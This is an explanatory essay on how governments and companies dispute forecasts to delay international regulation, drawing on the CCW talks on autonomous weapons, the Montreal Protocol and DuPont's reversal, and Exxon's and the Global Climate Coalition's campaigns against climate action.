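# Disputing capability forecasts as a way to delay international regulation of technology

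## How a dispute over a forecast can delay a treaty

Governments usually agree to international limits on a new technology, such as a chemical, a weapon or a kind of computer program, because of a forecast of what it will do or what harm it will cause within a period that matters to them. A government or company that opposes a limit can dispute the forecast without arguing against the limit itself. Diplomats have encountered this in talks on the ozone layer, the climate, biological weapons, cyber operations and AI.

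The talks on autonomous weapons are a simple example. In November 2017 governments sent experts to Geneva for their first formal meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty for restricting weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering. In a paper dated three days before the meeting opened, Russia called "the lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion, according to Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*. Russia argued that humankind still had only an approximate understanding of such weapons, and that civilian and military systems used the same technology, so restrictions could deprive everyone of its benefits. It also announced that it would accept no ban, moratorium or regulation.

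### Timeline, definition and evidence

A capability forecast is a statement about what a technology will be able to do, or what harm it will cause, and by when. Opponents can dispute three things about it.

- A timeline dispute is about whether or when the capability or harm will arrive. Russia's remark about working samples is an example.
- A definition dispute is about which systems or activities a rule would cover. The Russian Federation later objected that international law had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.
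- An evidence dispute is about how much proof governments need before a rule is justified. In the 1990s and 2000s, oil-exporting states and the United States contested how confident scientists could be that humans were changing the climate.

The climate example comes from *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how states and companies slow the climate talks. According to the review, the aim in that case was to postpone discussion of emissions targets. Much of the argument was over small differences in wording, as when "appreciable human influence" on the climate became "discernible human influence".

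Disputes over timelines, definitions and evidence should be distinguished because they end in different ways. A timeline dispute can end, sometimes suddenly, if someone builds the technology. Negotiators have to choose a definition, since no event will settle it for them. More research may settle a dispute over evidence, but only if the doubting side has said how much would be enough, and that side can always ask for more.

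The objections that a weapon does not yet exist and that it has no agreed definition tend to appear together. The Russian Federation (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality" and blamed the absence of both operating weapons and a shared working definition. Each objection supports the other, because there is nothing to define without an example, and without a definition nobody can say whether a weapon already in use counts as one.

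### Where talks can stop

A multilateral negotiation often starts with a discussion mandate, in which member states tell a group of diplomats or experts to study a subject without asking for a treaty. CCW states held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. According to Lawfare, the group's job was to "examine" emerging technologies and identify the rules that apply to them. A group with this kind of mandate can spend years disputing forecasts of what a technology will do and still be following its instructions.

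The next step is a negotiating mandate, which tells the group to produce treaty text and typically comes with meeting days and a deadline. Magnus Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed in October 2026 to hold twenty-five days of negotiation and produce a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The Russian Federation (2024) had already said it wanted the talks to continue on the basis of a "discussion mandate and the principle of consensus".

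The two mandates can differ by a single verb. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about two in the morning on the last night of the CCW conference of November 2026, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the verb was "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) put it, but did not commit to binding rules. Løvold is a partisan observer, and part of this account rests on what delegates said in the corridors, but the two reports agree on the outcome.

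If states get a negotiating mandate, they begin drafting the text and put contested words in square brackets. Delegations must resolve every bracket before they can finish. Disputes over definitions cause much of their delay at this stage. De Pryck and colleagues report that during the negotiation of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters lobbied against any version of the long-term goal that contained the word "carbon". "Decarbonization" and "carbon neutrality" would have singled out fossil fuels.

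The assembled states then adopt the treaty by accepting the finished text, and each state ratifies it by consenting to be bound through its own domestic procedure. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set the first emissions cuts for industrialised countries, but never ratified it. By then the dispute had changed subject. The United States objected that the protocol would hurt American companies, which was also a forecast, and that it set no binding targets for India and China.

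A government that loses an argument at one stage of the treaty process can raise it again at the next, or raise a different one. A treaty is probably easiest to stop in the early stages, because there is no text yet that anyone would have to reject in public.

### The consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) makes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement by objecting.

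A rough calculation shows how hard it is to avoid any objection. Suppose all 128 governments take part and each has a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the rest. The chance that none objects is then 0.99^128, or about 28%. If each has a 2% chance of objecting, it falls to about 8%. Real governments bargain, trade favours and follow their allies, so these figures can't be used to predict what will happen in Geneva, but they do show why near-universal support is not enough. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), but three weeks later the CCW could not agree on the word "negotiate".

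The consensus rule favours states that do not want a treaty, because nothing changes if governments fail to agree. A state that wants a treaty has to offer a forecast that every government in the room accepts, while a state that opposes it needs neither a majority nor a better theory. The opposing state can say that the weapons do not exist yet without saying when they will, so it makes no forecast that could turn out wrong.

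For a state that wants to delay a treaty, questioning the science has advantages over refusing outright. Refusal can damage a country's reputation, which is why the Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, gives a mocking "Fossil of the Day" award at climate conferences to countries it thinks it can embarrass. Questioning the science sounds more responsible. It may also give hesitant governments a reason to hold back, and it leaves the other side to find more evidence.

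Depledge (2008) observes in *Striving for No* that some delegations join negotiations to prevent a deal, though scholars often assume that they all want one. Depledge's case is Saudi Arabia in the climate talks, which also run on consensus. The veto is less useful to poorer countries, because holding out takes staff. De Pryck and colleagues note that these countries send smaller delegations with fewer scientists and lawyers, and struggle to cover parallel meetings or to keep going when the talks run into the night.

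There is still a serious case for consensus. Russia's 2018 paper praised the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against the legitimate defence interests of states, and a weapons treaty would restrain little without the states that build the weapons. Critics of the climate talks have suggested a seven-eighths majority as a compromise. In a body of 128 voting states, it would then take seventeen objections to block a decision, instead of one.

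### Procedural and substantial obstruction

De Pryck and colleagues sort the ways of slowing climate talks into two kinds. One is procedural obstruction, which targets the negotiating process. Delegates raise repeated points of order, knowing that a chair can hardly deny a government the floor. They also take up influential posts. A delegate from an oil-exporting state chaired the main coalition of developing countries in six of the eleven years from 1994 to 2004. Another tactic is to make progress on one item depend on progress on another. Saudi Arabia, for example, would let talks on adapting to climate change advance only alongside talks on the economic losses that climate policy might cause.

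Substantial obstruction targets the content of a negotiation, meaning whether an issue gets onto the agenda and how the parties frame, scope and define it. Disputing a forecast to delay a treaty is a form of substantial obstruction.

Procedural disputes can also delay a treaty without any disagreement over a forecast. The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons ran into trouble on its first day over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). But procedural and forecast disputes often work together, since an open scientific question is a respectable reason for moving an item to the next session. In the climate talks on adaptation, industrialised countries said that scientists could not yet attribute particular impacts to climate change, and called for further studies. In 2005 the subject went into a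 work programme, which in effect meant years more of discussion.

A finer classification comes from Falzon, Shaia and colleagues (2023), in *Tactical Opposition*. They studied a single long fight, over whether wealthy countries should pay for the damage that climate change does to vulnerable ones. Vanuatu proposed such payments in 1991, and more than thirty years passed before governments agreed to set up a financing mechanism. Working from documents, interviews and observation of the talks, the researchers identified fourteen tactics, according to CSSN's *Tactical Opposition* (2023), a summary by the Climate Social Science Network, to which they belong. De Pryck and colleagues report the tactics in four groups:

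- limiting the scope of an issue, for example by keeping it off the agenda;
- reducing transparency, for example by impeding the collection of information about it;
- manipulating language, for example by supporting ambiguous text;
- promoting solutions that change little, for example by preferring further discussion to a decision.

The second group matters more to forecasts than it may seem, because a state that prevents others from gathering data can later point out that the data are missing. The whole scheme grew out of one issue in one set of talks, and De Pryck and colleagues caution that other scholars have had little time to apply it. Applying it to weapons or AI is an analogy, though the CCW's word "elaborate" fits the third and fourth groups fairly well.

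### What bad faith means

The same network, CSSN, has since published *Climate Obstruction in the UNFCCC* (2025), a guide for people who attend climate negotiations. Its entry "deny credibility" covers claims that too little is known to justify stronger action. Another, "strategic pessimism", covers claims that change is impossible, including misrepresentations of science where the real objections are political or economic. Those misrepresentations are hard to identify because an observer hears the objection but has to guess the reason for it.

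Two analysts interpreted Russia's 2017 paper differently. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology at the Center for a New American Security, found the Russian position incongruous because Russian companies were claiming to develop the weapons that their government said did not exist. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military robotics, thought the position was more nuanced than its strongest language suggested, because Russians were also unsure how AI would work on a battlefield. Both remarks appeared in the same Defense One article, and both could be right.

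Most technology forecasts are uncertain, so someone who sincerely doubts a forecast and someone who wants to delay a treaty can raise the same objection. A delegation may ask for more time to review a text because it wants to push the decision into next year, or because it has only three people and they have not had time to read it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Recognizing and Resisting Obstruction at COP30*, written to help readers spot delaying tactics, warns that "not every disagreement is obstruction". A government may also have good reason to wait when better information is coming.

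A government disputes a forecast in bad faith when its stated doubt is not the reason for its position. The test is whether it would change its position if the doubt were resolved, though often nobody can run that test. If working samples of the technology appeared and the government still opposed the rule exactly as before, the lack of samples was not the reason for its opposition.

A government can act in bad faith in this sense without lying. Its delegate can voice a well-founded and sincere doubt while the government uses it as cover for a commercial or military interest, so the quality of the doubt is poor evidence of the motive. Open opposition is not bad faith. A state that says it wants to keep its weapons free of new rules has given its reason, and others can bargain with it on that basis. Russia did something close to this in Geneva when it ruled out regulation altogether, in the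 same week that it made its argument about samples.

A state may also have mixed motives for disputing a forecast. Its defence ministry may want the weapon while its diplomats sincerely doubt that it will work, and the position they present in Geneva reflects both. Even the people who wrote the diplomats' instructions may be unable to say which motive led to that position.

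## The ozone treaty, signed while the forecasts were still disputed

In 1975 DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), said what evidence would make it stop producing them, so its later conduct is easier to judge than that of most opponents of regulation. Manufacturers put these synthetic gases into refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. DuPont opposed most limits on CFCs for a decade, backed an international limit in 1986, and in 1988 promised to stop making them. Governments signed the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about how much ozone the world would lose. According to the United Nations (2018), the ozone layer is healing and should recover by around the middle of the century.

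### The hypothesis and the industry's reply

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. Scientists knew of nothing in the lower atmosphere that would break the gases down. They would therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. The atmospheric chemist Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, wrote the main reactions as a cycle:

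Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. It can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before another process removes it, according to *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk by the US government scientist Albritton on the research behind the treaty. *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in *Reason* magazine, reports that Molina and Rowland expected an ozone loss of 7 to 13% over a hundred years.

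CFC producers replied that the theory was unproven. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy written with help from company officials, describes their campaign. The industry put $3–5 million into research, and DuPont told Congress it was safe to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont also pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". It did not define "credible" or "significant", so it could decide for itself when the evidence was good enough.

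American regulators acted while the science was still disputed. In 1975 a federal task force deferred its decision to a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. The Academy upheld the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone in September 1976 but advised postponing regulation, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. A month later two federal agencies proposed to phase out CFCs in spray cans, and a ban followed in 1978. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* noted that most European countries and Japan were more cautious about regulating. European producers gained from that caution. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost about 20% of the world market because they lost the spray-can trade.

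### The Academy's changing forecasts

The Academy kept revising its estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it went on releasing CFCs.

- In 1976 the estimate was 7.5%.
- In 1979 it was 16.5%, with half of the loss due within thirty years. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported both figures, along with a British government report that doubted whether such estimates meant much.
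- In 1982 it was perhaps 6%, by Cicerone's reckoning in an appendix to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982). The Council carries out the Academy's studies.
- Maxwell and Briscoe give 2 to 4% as the range in the Academy's reports of the early 1980s. By 1984, according to Reason, the Academy had concluded that total ozone might even increase.

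The forecasts changed mostly because chemists remeasured reaction rates in the laboratory, found that several were faster or slower than they had thought, and added reactions that earlier models had left out. Assumptions about other gases also mattered, because carbon dioxide and methane offset part of the effect of chlorine. Scientists were much surer of the mechanism than of the size of the total loss. Cicerone warned that the estimates could keep changing in either direction, but field measurements had supported every element of the original hypothesis, and he saw no serious doubt that chlorine was attacking ozone about 40 kilometres up.

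Producers used the fall in the estimates to their advantage. "The (chlorofluorocarbon) industry jumped all over those low numbers," Rowland told the Los Angeles Times (1986). *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), a paper that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American producers' trade association, sent to a United Nations committee in Copenhagen, described the drop from 16.5% to between 5 and 7% as the most striking development of the previous two years. The paper's figures were sound and close to Cicerone's, and it conceded that further changes in either direction were likely.

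The association argued that statisticians could now detect a change in total ozone of 1 to 2% a decade, so governments could delay regulation until either the theory allowed confident predictions or measurements showed a significant decline. This was at least a stated standard of proof, which DuPont's pledge had lacked. But the same paper estimated that CFCs should have reduced ozone by only 0.5 to 0.8% by 1980, which was too little to detect, so the absence of a trend was no evidence against the theory. Waiting for a trend was also risky because most chlorine compounds stay in the atmosphere for about a century, according to Albritton, so ozone would go on falling for some time even if all releases stopped at once.

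The lower forecasts reduced the pressure for regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed in 1980 to extend its CFC controls beyond spray cans, and DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the proposal. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for wider regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

### What the negotiators knew in September 1987

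By the mid-1980s growing demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the loss of the spray-can trade. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began to test how rising production would affect ozone, and found significant losses under almost every scenario. In September DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit. It explained that it had advised waiting because ozone would fall only slowly and research would soon settle the question. It now thought that an adequate understanding was many years away and that, with production rising, this uncertainty made a limit prudent in the meantime.

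According to Albritton, the scientists who advised the Montreal negotiators gave them forecasts for different levels of CFC releases. If releases went on growing by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. If governments froze releases, the average loss would be at most about 2%, but losses would reach 4% at 40 degrees north and 7% at 60 degrees north. A freeze would therefore not protect northern countries, which would need a substantial cut in releases to keep their losses within the natural range.

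The measurements were less helpful because scientists disputed them. Satellite and ground instruments showed ozone falling, in places faster than the models predicted. Some scientists took this as support for the theory. Others replied that the satellite sensors drifted, that volcanic dust distorted some of the ground readings, and that six or seven years was too short to establish a trend. Albritton says that in September 1987 scientists did not entirely believe the observations, but that theory could justify some strong predictions.

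In 1985, British scientists had also reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or natural processes had caused it. Albritton reports that the hole was not part of the treaty's stated rationale. Maxwell and Briscoe nevertheless think it broke the political stalemate, because it drew more attention from the press and the public than a downward trend ever had. The two accounts are compatible, since governments can respond to an alarming event without citing it in the treaty.

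Nobody had settled how much ozone the world would lose, but the parties to the dispute agreed that growth in CFC use would make the loss worse, and that was enough agreement for a first limit. DuPont accepted in its own statement that all the models predicted significant depletion if CFC use grew fast for long enough.

### DuPont's reversal in March 1988

The evidence grew stronger soon after the signing. In October 1987 an Antarctic expedition found that chlorine chemicals were the main cause of the ozone hole, according to a later page of the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March in a letter quoted by the campaign group Greenpeace (1997). He repeated the 1975 pledge and wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

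Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific review, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Less than a week later, and three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced it would end production altogether. It gave no timetable at first, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* pointed out.

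Heckert said afterwards that the company had acted as soon as hard evidence appeared. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the decision followed from the change of strategy in 1986, when the company had seen that substitutes would sell at five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, which were no longer very profitable.

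The dates fit both sincere doubt and commercial interest. DuPont changed its position when the evidence arrived, as a sincere doubter would, but by then the change also suited it commercially. Strong evidence in about 1981, when the company had no substitute ready to sell, would have been a better test of its sincerity. The timing does count somewhat against a purely commercial explanation, because DuPont had identified substitutes by about 1980 but shelved them until production was rising, regulation threatened and its own scientists were forecasting ozone losses.

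### How the treaty's limits could tighten

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are related compounds containing bromine. Because it names each chemical, it left little room to dispute definitions. It weights each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so a country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1.0) and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) had a calculated production of 180 tonnes. The negotiators listed one of the halons before settling its weight, which the text gives as "to be determined".

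The treaty took effect once eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it, provided they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. No single government could delay it, but the largest consumers together could. It then worked in three steps.

1. Parties froze their consumption of the five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989. They were to cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. The 50% cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise.
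2. From 1990, and at least every four years afterwards, parties had to review the limits against current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They had to convene expert panels at least a year before each review.
3. On the basis of that review, parties could adjust the limits. They had to try for consensus, but if that failed, two-thirds of the parties voting could decide, provided that they represented at least half of the parties' consumption. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, and took effect six months after official notice.

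These rules limited what a government could block by disputing the forecasts. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government that doubted the forecast had to win a large majority to prevent the 50% cut, and it could not veto a deeper one. In the talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, one doubtful government can block a new rule. The protocol's scheduled reviews also gave sceptics a date to present new evidence without delaying the first limit.

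The parties first used the adjustment procedure in London in June 1990. The decision, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), cites the assessments as its basis. The adjustments came into force in March 1991. The table compares the CFC consumption each timetable allowed an industrialised country, as a percentage of the 1986 level.

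| Year | Timetable of 1987 | Timetable of 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 |

Less than three years after the signing, the London timetable dropped the small cut due in 1993 and replaced a permanent 50% allowance with a complete phase-out. The parties tightened the limits again in Copenhagen in 1992, and those adjustments also bound all of them, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

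The procedure applied only to chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The voting rule favoured countries that consumed large amounts of the chemicals. An amendment agreed in London and published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced the consumption condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

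### Why it worked, and what a drafter can copy

The CFC industry was unusually concentrated. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers, and in the mid-1970s DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of world capacity. When DuPont changed sides, the opposition lost its leader. CFCs had many users, but the gases made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so few users had much reason to fight. Treaty drafters can check whether an industry has these features but cannot create them.

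Substitutes also mattered, although companies did not have them ready when governments signed the treaty. DuPont said in 1986 that it could introduce alternatives in about five years if it had an incentive, which neither the market nor regulation had yet provided. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of the rules. Electronics companies did not wait for DuPont's products. They switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Drafters can give companies a reason to develop a substitute by setting a dated limit, but this works only if a substitute is technically possible.

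American law put pressure on the producers before any treaty existed. According to Rabin's *Ozone Depletion Revisited*, the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 told the EPA to regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer. By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The company preferred a weaker international treaty that would also bind its European competitors. This is probably the best explanation of why it wanted a treaty rather than merely tolerating one. A government can copy the tactic by legislating at home first, but this requires a large market whose government is willing to legislate, which the wording of a treaty cannot create.

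Trade measures are easier to copy. Parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and the text provided for later bans on products containing them. Parties could exempt a non-party that met the limits and supplied its data. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing customers without gaining much freedom. It is hard to say how many governments joined for this reason, because the treaty also gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, and in London industrialised countries agreed to a fund to help them pay. Trade bans also work only if customs officers can recognise the banned goods.

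Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives all had to align, and they expected climate policy to be harder because its costs would fall on concentrated industries. One successful treaty is not enough evidence to determine how much each cause contributed. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, called the case "remarkably particular". Drafters can still copy the treaty's trade measures, help for poorer countries, scheduled assessments and adjustment procedure. The adjustment procedure is an obvious model for AI rules, but it is difficult to get governments to accept majority adjustment before they know which later decisions they will dislike.

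## How companies and oil states disputed warming forecasts

In June 1986, two DuPont scientists forecast serious ozone losses, and by September the company had changed its public position. Exxon's scientists began warning their managers about global warming in the late 1970s, but in 2013 its chief executive was still telling shareholders that the main causes of climate change were uncertain. Historians now have both Exxon's internal forecasts and its public statements, and the difference between them is unusually good evidence of bad faith.

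### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*) searched 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 forecasts that could be checked against later temperatures. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts, mostly with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

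One test compared the forecast rate of warming with the measured rate, usually up to 2019. Another allowed for wrong guesses about emissions, since a model can be right about the climate and still miss the temperature if people burn more or less fuel than expected. For this test the authors divided the warming by the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

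implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming in degrees Celsius, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. A forecast of 0.8°C for a forcing of 1.6 would imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling.

A forecast counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the measurements included zero. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed the test of warming over time (63%), and 12 passed the test that allowed for emissions (75%). Some graphs showed several emissions scenarios, and when each graph or table was counted only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test (83%). The published range is therefore 63 to 83%. The forecasts averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models from 1970 to 2007.

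This way of counting favors forecasts with wide error bars, because they are harder to contradict. The paper also reports skill scores, which compare a forecast's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%. The Exxon forecasts averaged 67% and the outside models 69%. The earliest forecast, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored worst.

### What the company told the public

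In 1988 an internal Exxon memo set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. An Exxon graph from 1982 had implied a difference in warming of 1.3°C.

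The company also disputed whether scientists could detect human influence on the climate. Eleven of its documents from 1979 to 1985 had contained estimates of when they would be able to, and the median was 2000, give or take five years. In 2004 the company, by then called ExxonMobil, said that uncertainties still limited anyone's ability to determine the human role in recent climate change.

A forecast's later accuracy does not show that Exxon knew it would be right. The level of doubt its scientists expressed at the time is stronger evidence of what the company knew. Their forecasts had an uncertainty of about 21%, compared with 16% for those of independent researchers, and the scientists never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen. Although executives can disbelieve their own scientists, many of Exxon's managers received the briefing that contained the 1982 graph, and in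 the 1988 memo doubt was a message to promote.

Five of the twelve documents with forecasts were peer-reviewed papers, so some of this knowledge was never secret, and the company was telling other scientists one thing and the general public another. Supran and colleagues are not neutral, because two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. The news story *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* quotes a reply on ExxonMobil's behalf, which said that its understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community". That is close to what the study found, but it does not explain the public statements, because the broader community had announced a human influence on the climate in 1995.

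### The Global Climate Coalition

Oil and coal companies, electric utilities and manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on greenhouse gases. *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a hostile history by the Climate Investigations Center based largely on the coalition's own papers, puts members' dues at $1 million from July 1994 to December 1995 and $3 million in the tax years 1996 and 1997.

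The most revealing of these papers is a draft guide to climate science from December 1995. Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who co-chaired the coalition's science committee, wrote it. According to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, an archive page summarizing the draft, Bernstein wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, including the potential impact of human emissions, was "well established and cannot be denied". He also reviewed the theories of well-known sceptics and found them unconvincing, but coalition members cut the five pages on them before publication. Also in December 1995, the coalition's bulletin cited two of the sceptics he had dismissed, Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen.

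The committee approved a version with the conclusion that claims of a significant human impact so far "seem unsubstantiated". This does not strictly contradict Bernstein's sentence about the greenhouse effect, because someone can accept that emissions will warm the planet and doubt that anyone has yet measured the warming. Ozone scientists held a similar position on ozone loss in the early 1980s. Cutting the pages is harder to excuse, because the coalition went on promoting arguments that its own expert had examined and rejected.

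BP was the first member to leave, in 1996. It argued that the time to consider climate policy was "when the possibility cannot be discounted" that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, rather than after the link had been proved. Ford left in 1999 and later cited the scientific consensus as its reason. Seven other companies also left between 1996 and 2000, so companies with a large economic stake in fossil fuels did not have to keep disputing the science.

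### The 1998 plan and the Kyoto Protocol

In December 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which still needed the Senate's approval. Four months later Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, circulated a draft plan for a campaign against the treaty. Staff from Exxon, Chevron and the utility Southern Company and members of several conservative think tanks had helped write the plan.

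The *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) listed conditions under which "victory will be achieved", including that average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and that supporters of the treaty appeared "out of touch with reality". It proposed to recruit and train five scientists who were new to the public debate, brief science writers in the twenty largest media markets and supply materials to schools. It put the cost at $2 million up to November 1998, when governments were to meet in Buenos Aires, with most of the spending on a $5 million science centre to come later.

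The plan also explains the decision to argue about science. Opponents of the treaty had mostly argued that it would be expensive. The plan treats this objection as valid but politically weak, because it made the United States look as if it put its own lifestyle above "the greater concerns of mankind". It argues that doubts about the science would put American negotiators in "a stronger moral position" and free them from making concessions. In a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty when told that some scientists thought there was too little evidence of a long-term, human-caused change.

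The writers may still have believed the claims they wanted to publicise. They asserted that most "true climate scientists" thought the science did not support Kyoto, and they did not admit otherwise anywhere in the plan. But they already opposed the treaty on economic grounds and chose the scientific argument because they expected it to work better. This is strategic doubt, meaning doubt voiced to delay a decision, whatever the speaker believes.

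It is unclear how much difference the plan made. The document was a draft that still needed funders, and it soon leaked. The Congressional Record (1998) shows a speaker in Congress attacking it on 27 April. There is better evidence that the coalition's lobbying had influence. The coalition met senior American officials at least ten times in 1996 and 1997. In 2001, after President George W. Bush had rejected the protocol, State Department officials drafted a line for an under secretary to use with the group: "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Officials tend to flatter lobbyists, so the line is weak evidence that the lobbying caused the rejection. De Pryck and colleagues cite research that attributes the failure to ratify almost entirely to conflicts within the executive branch and the legislature. The public reasons were costs and competition with China, arguments that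 the petroleum group had thought too selfish to win the debate.

### How governments approve a scientific summary

States could also dispute the forecasts in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations created in 1988 to report to governments on the state of climate research. Scientists write the IPCC's long reports. Government delegates must then approve each report's short Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors present. The summaries are not binding, but negotiators in the separate climate treaty talks treat them as authoritative.

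During an approval session a delegate can ask the authors to delete a phrase, add a qualifier or justify their confidence in a finding. The authors defend the sentence or offer a new one. If the meeting can't agree, a smaller group works on the sentence, sometimes for hours, and brings it back. A delegation that still objects may have to settle for having its objection recorded in the minutes.

The procedure commits governments to the findings, since each has had a chance to object. It also lets opponents weaken a sentence during the session and afterwards dismiss the summary as politics. The Global Climate Coalition's science committee preferred to quote the underlying chapters because, it said, the summaries were "the end result of a government negotiation".

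### "Appreciable" and "discernible"

In November 1995 delegates met in Madrid to approve the summary of the IPCC's second major assessment. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023) describes how Saudi Arabia, with the support of American lobbyists, tried to block a sentence reporting that scientists could already identify a human effect on the climate despite remaining uncertainties. Saudi delegates stayed away from some of the smaller meetings held to settle the wording, then contested it in the full session.

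The approved text changed "appreciable" to "discernible", stating that "the balance of evidence suggests that there is a discernible human influence on global ...". In ordinary English, "discernible" is the weaker word, because an influence can be large enough to detect but too small to matter. The opponents had weakened the wording but failed to keep out the finding, which governments jointly accepted for the first time.

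The coalition objected even to the weaker word, and in 1996 it criticised the phrase in a paper for the State Department. In a memo to journalists the same year, it accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", alleged improper changes to the report, and singled out the climate scientist Ben Santer. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *Broad Consensus or "Scientific Cleansing"?*, called this an organised attack designed to discredit the report's conclusions. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, called the allegations "completely unjustified", and the American Meteorological Society defended Santer.

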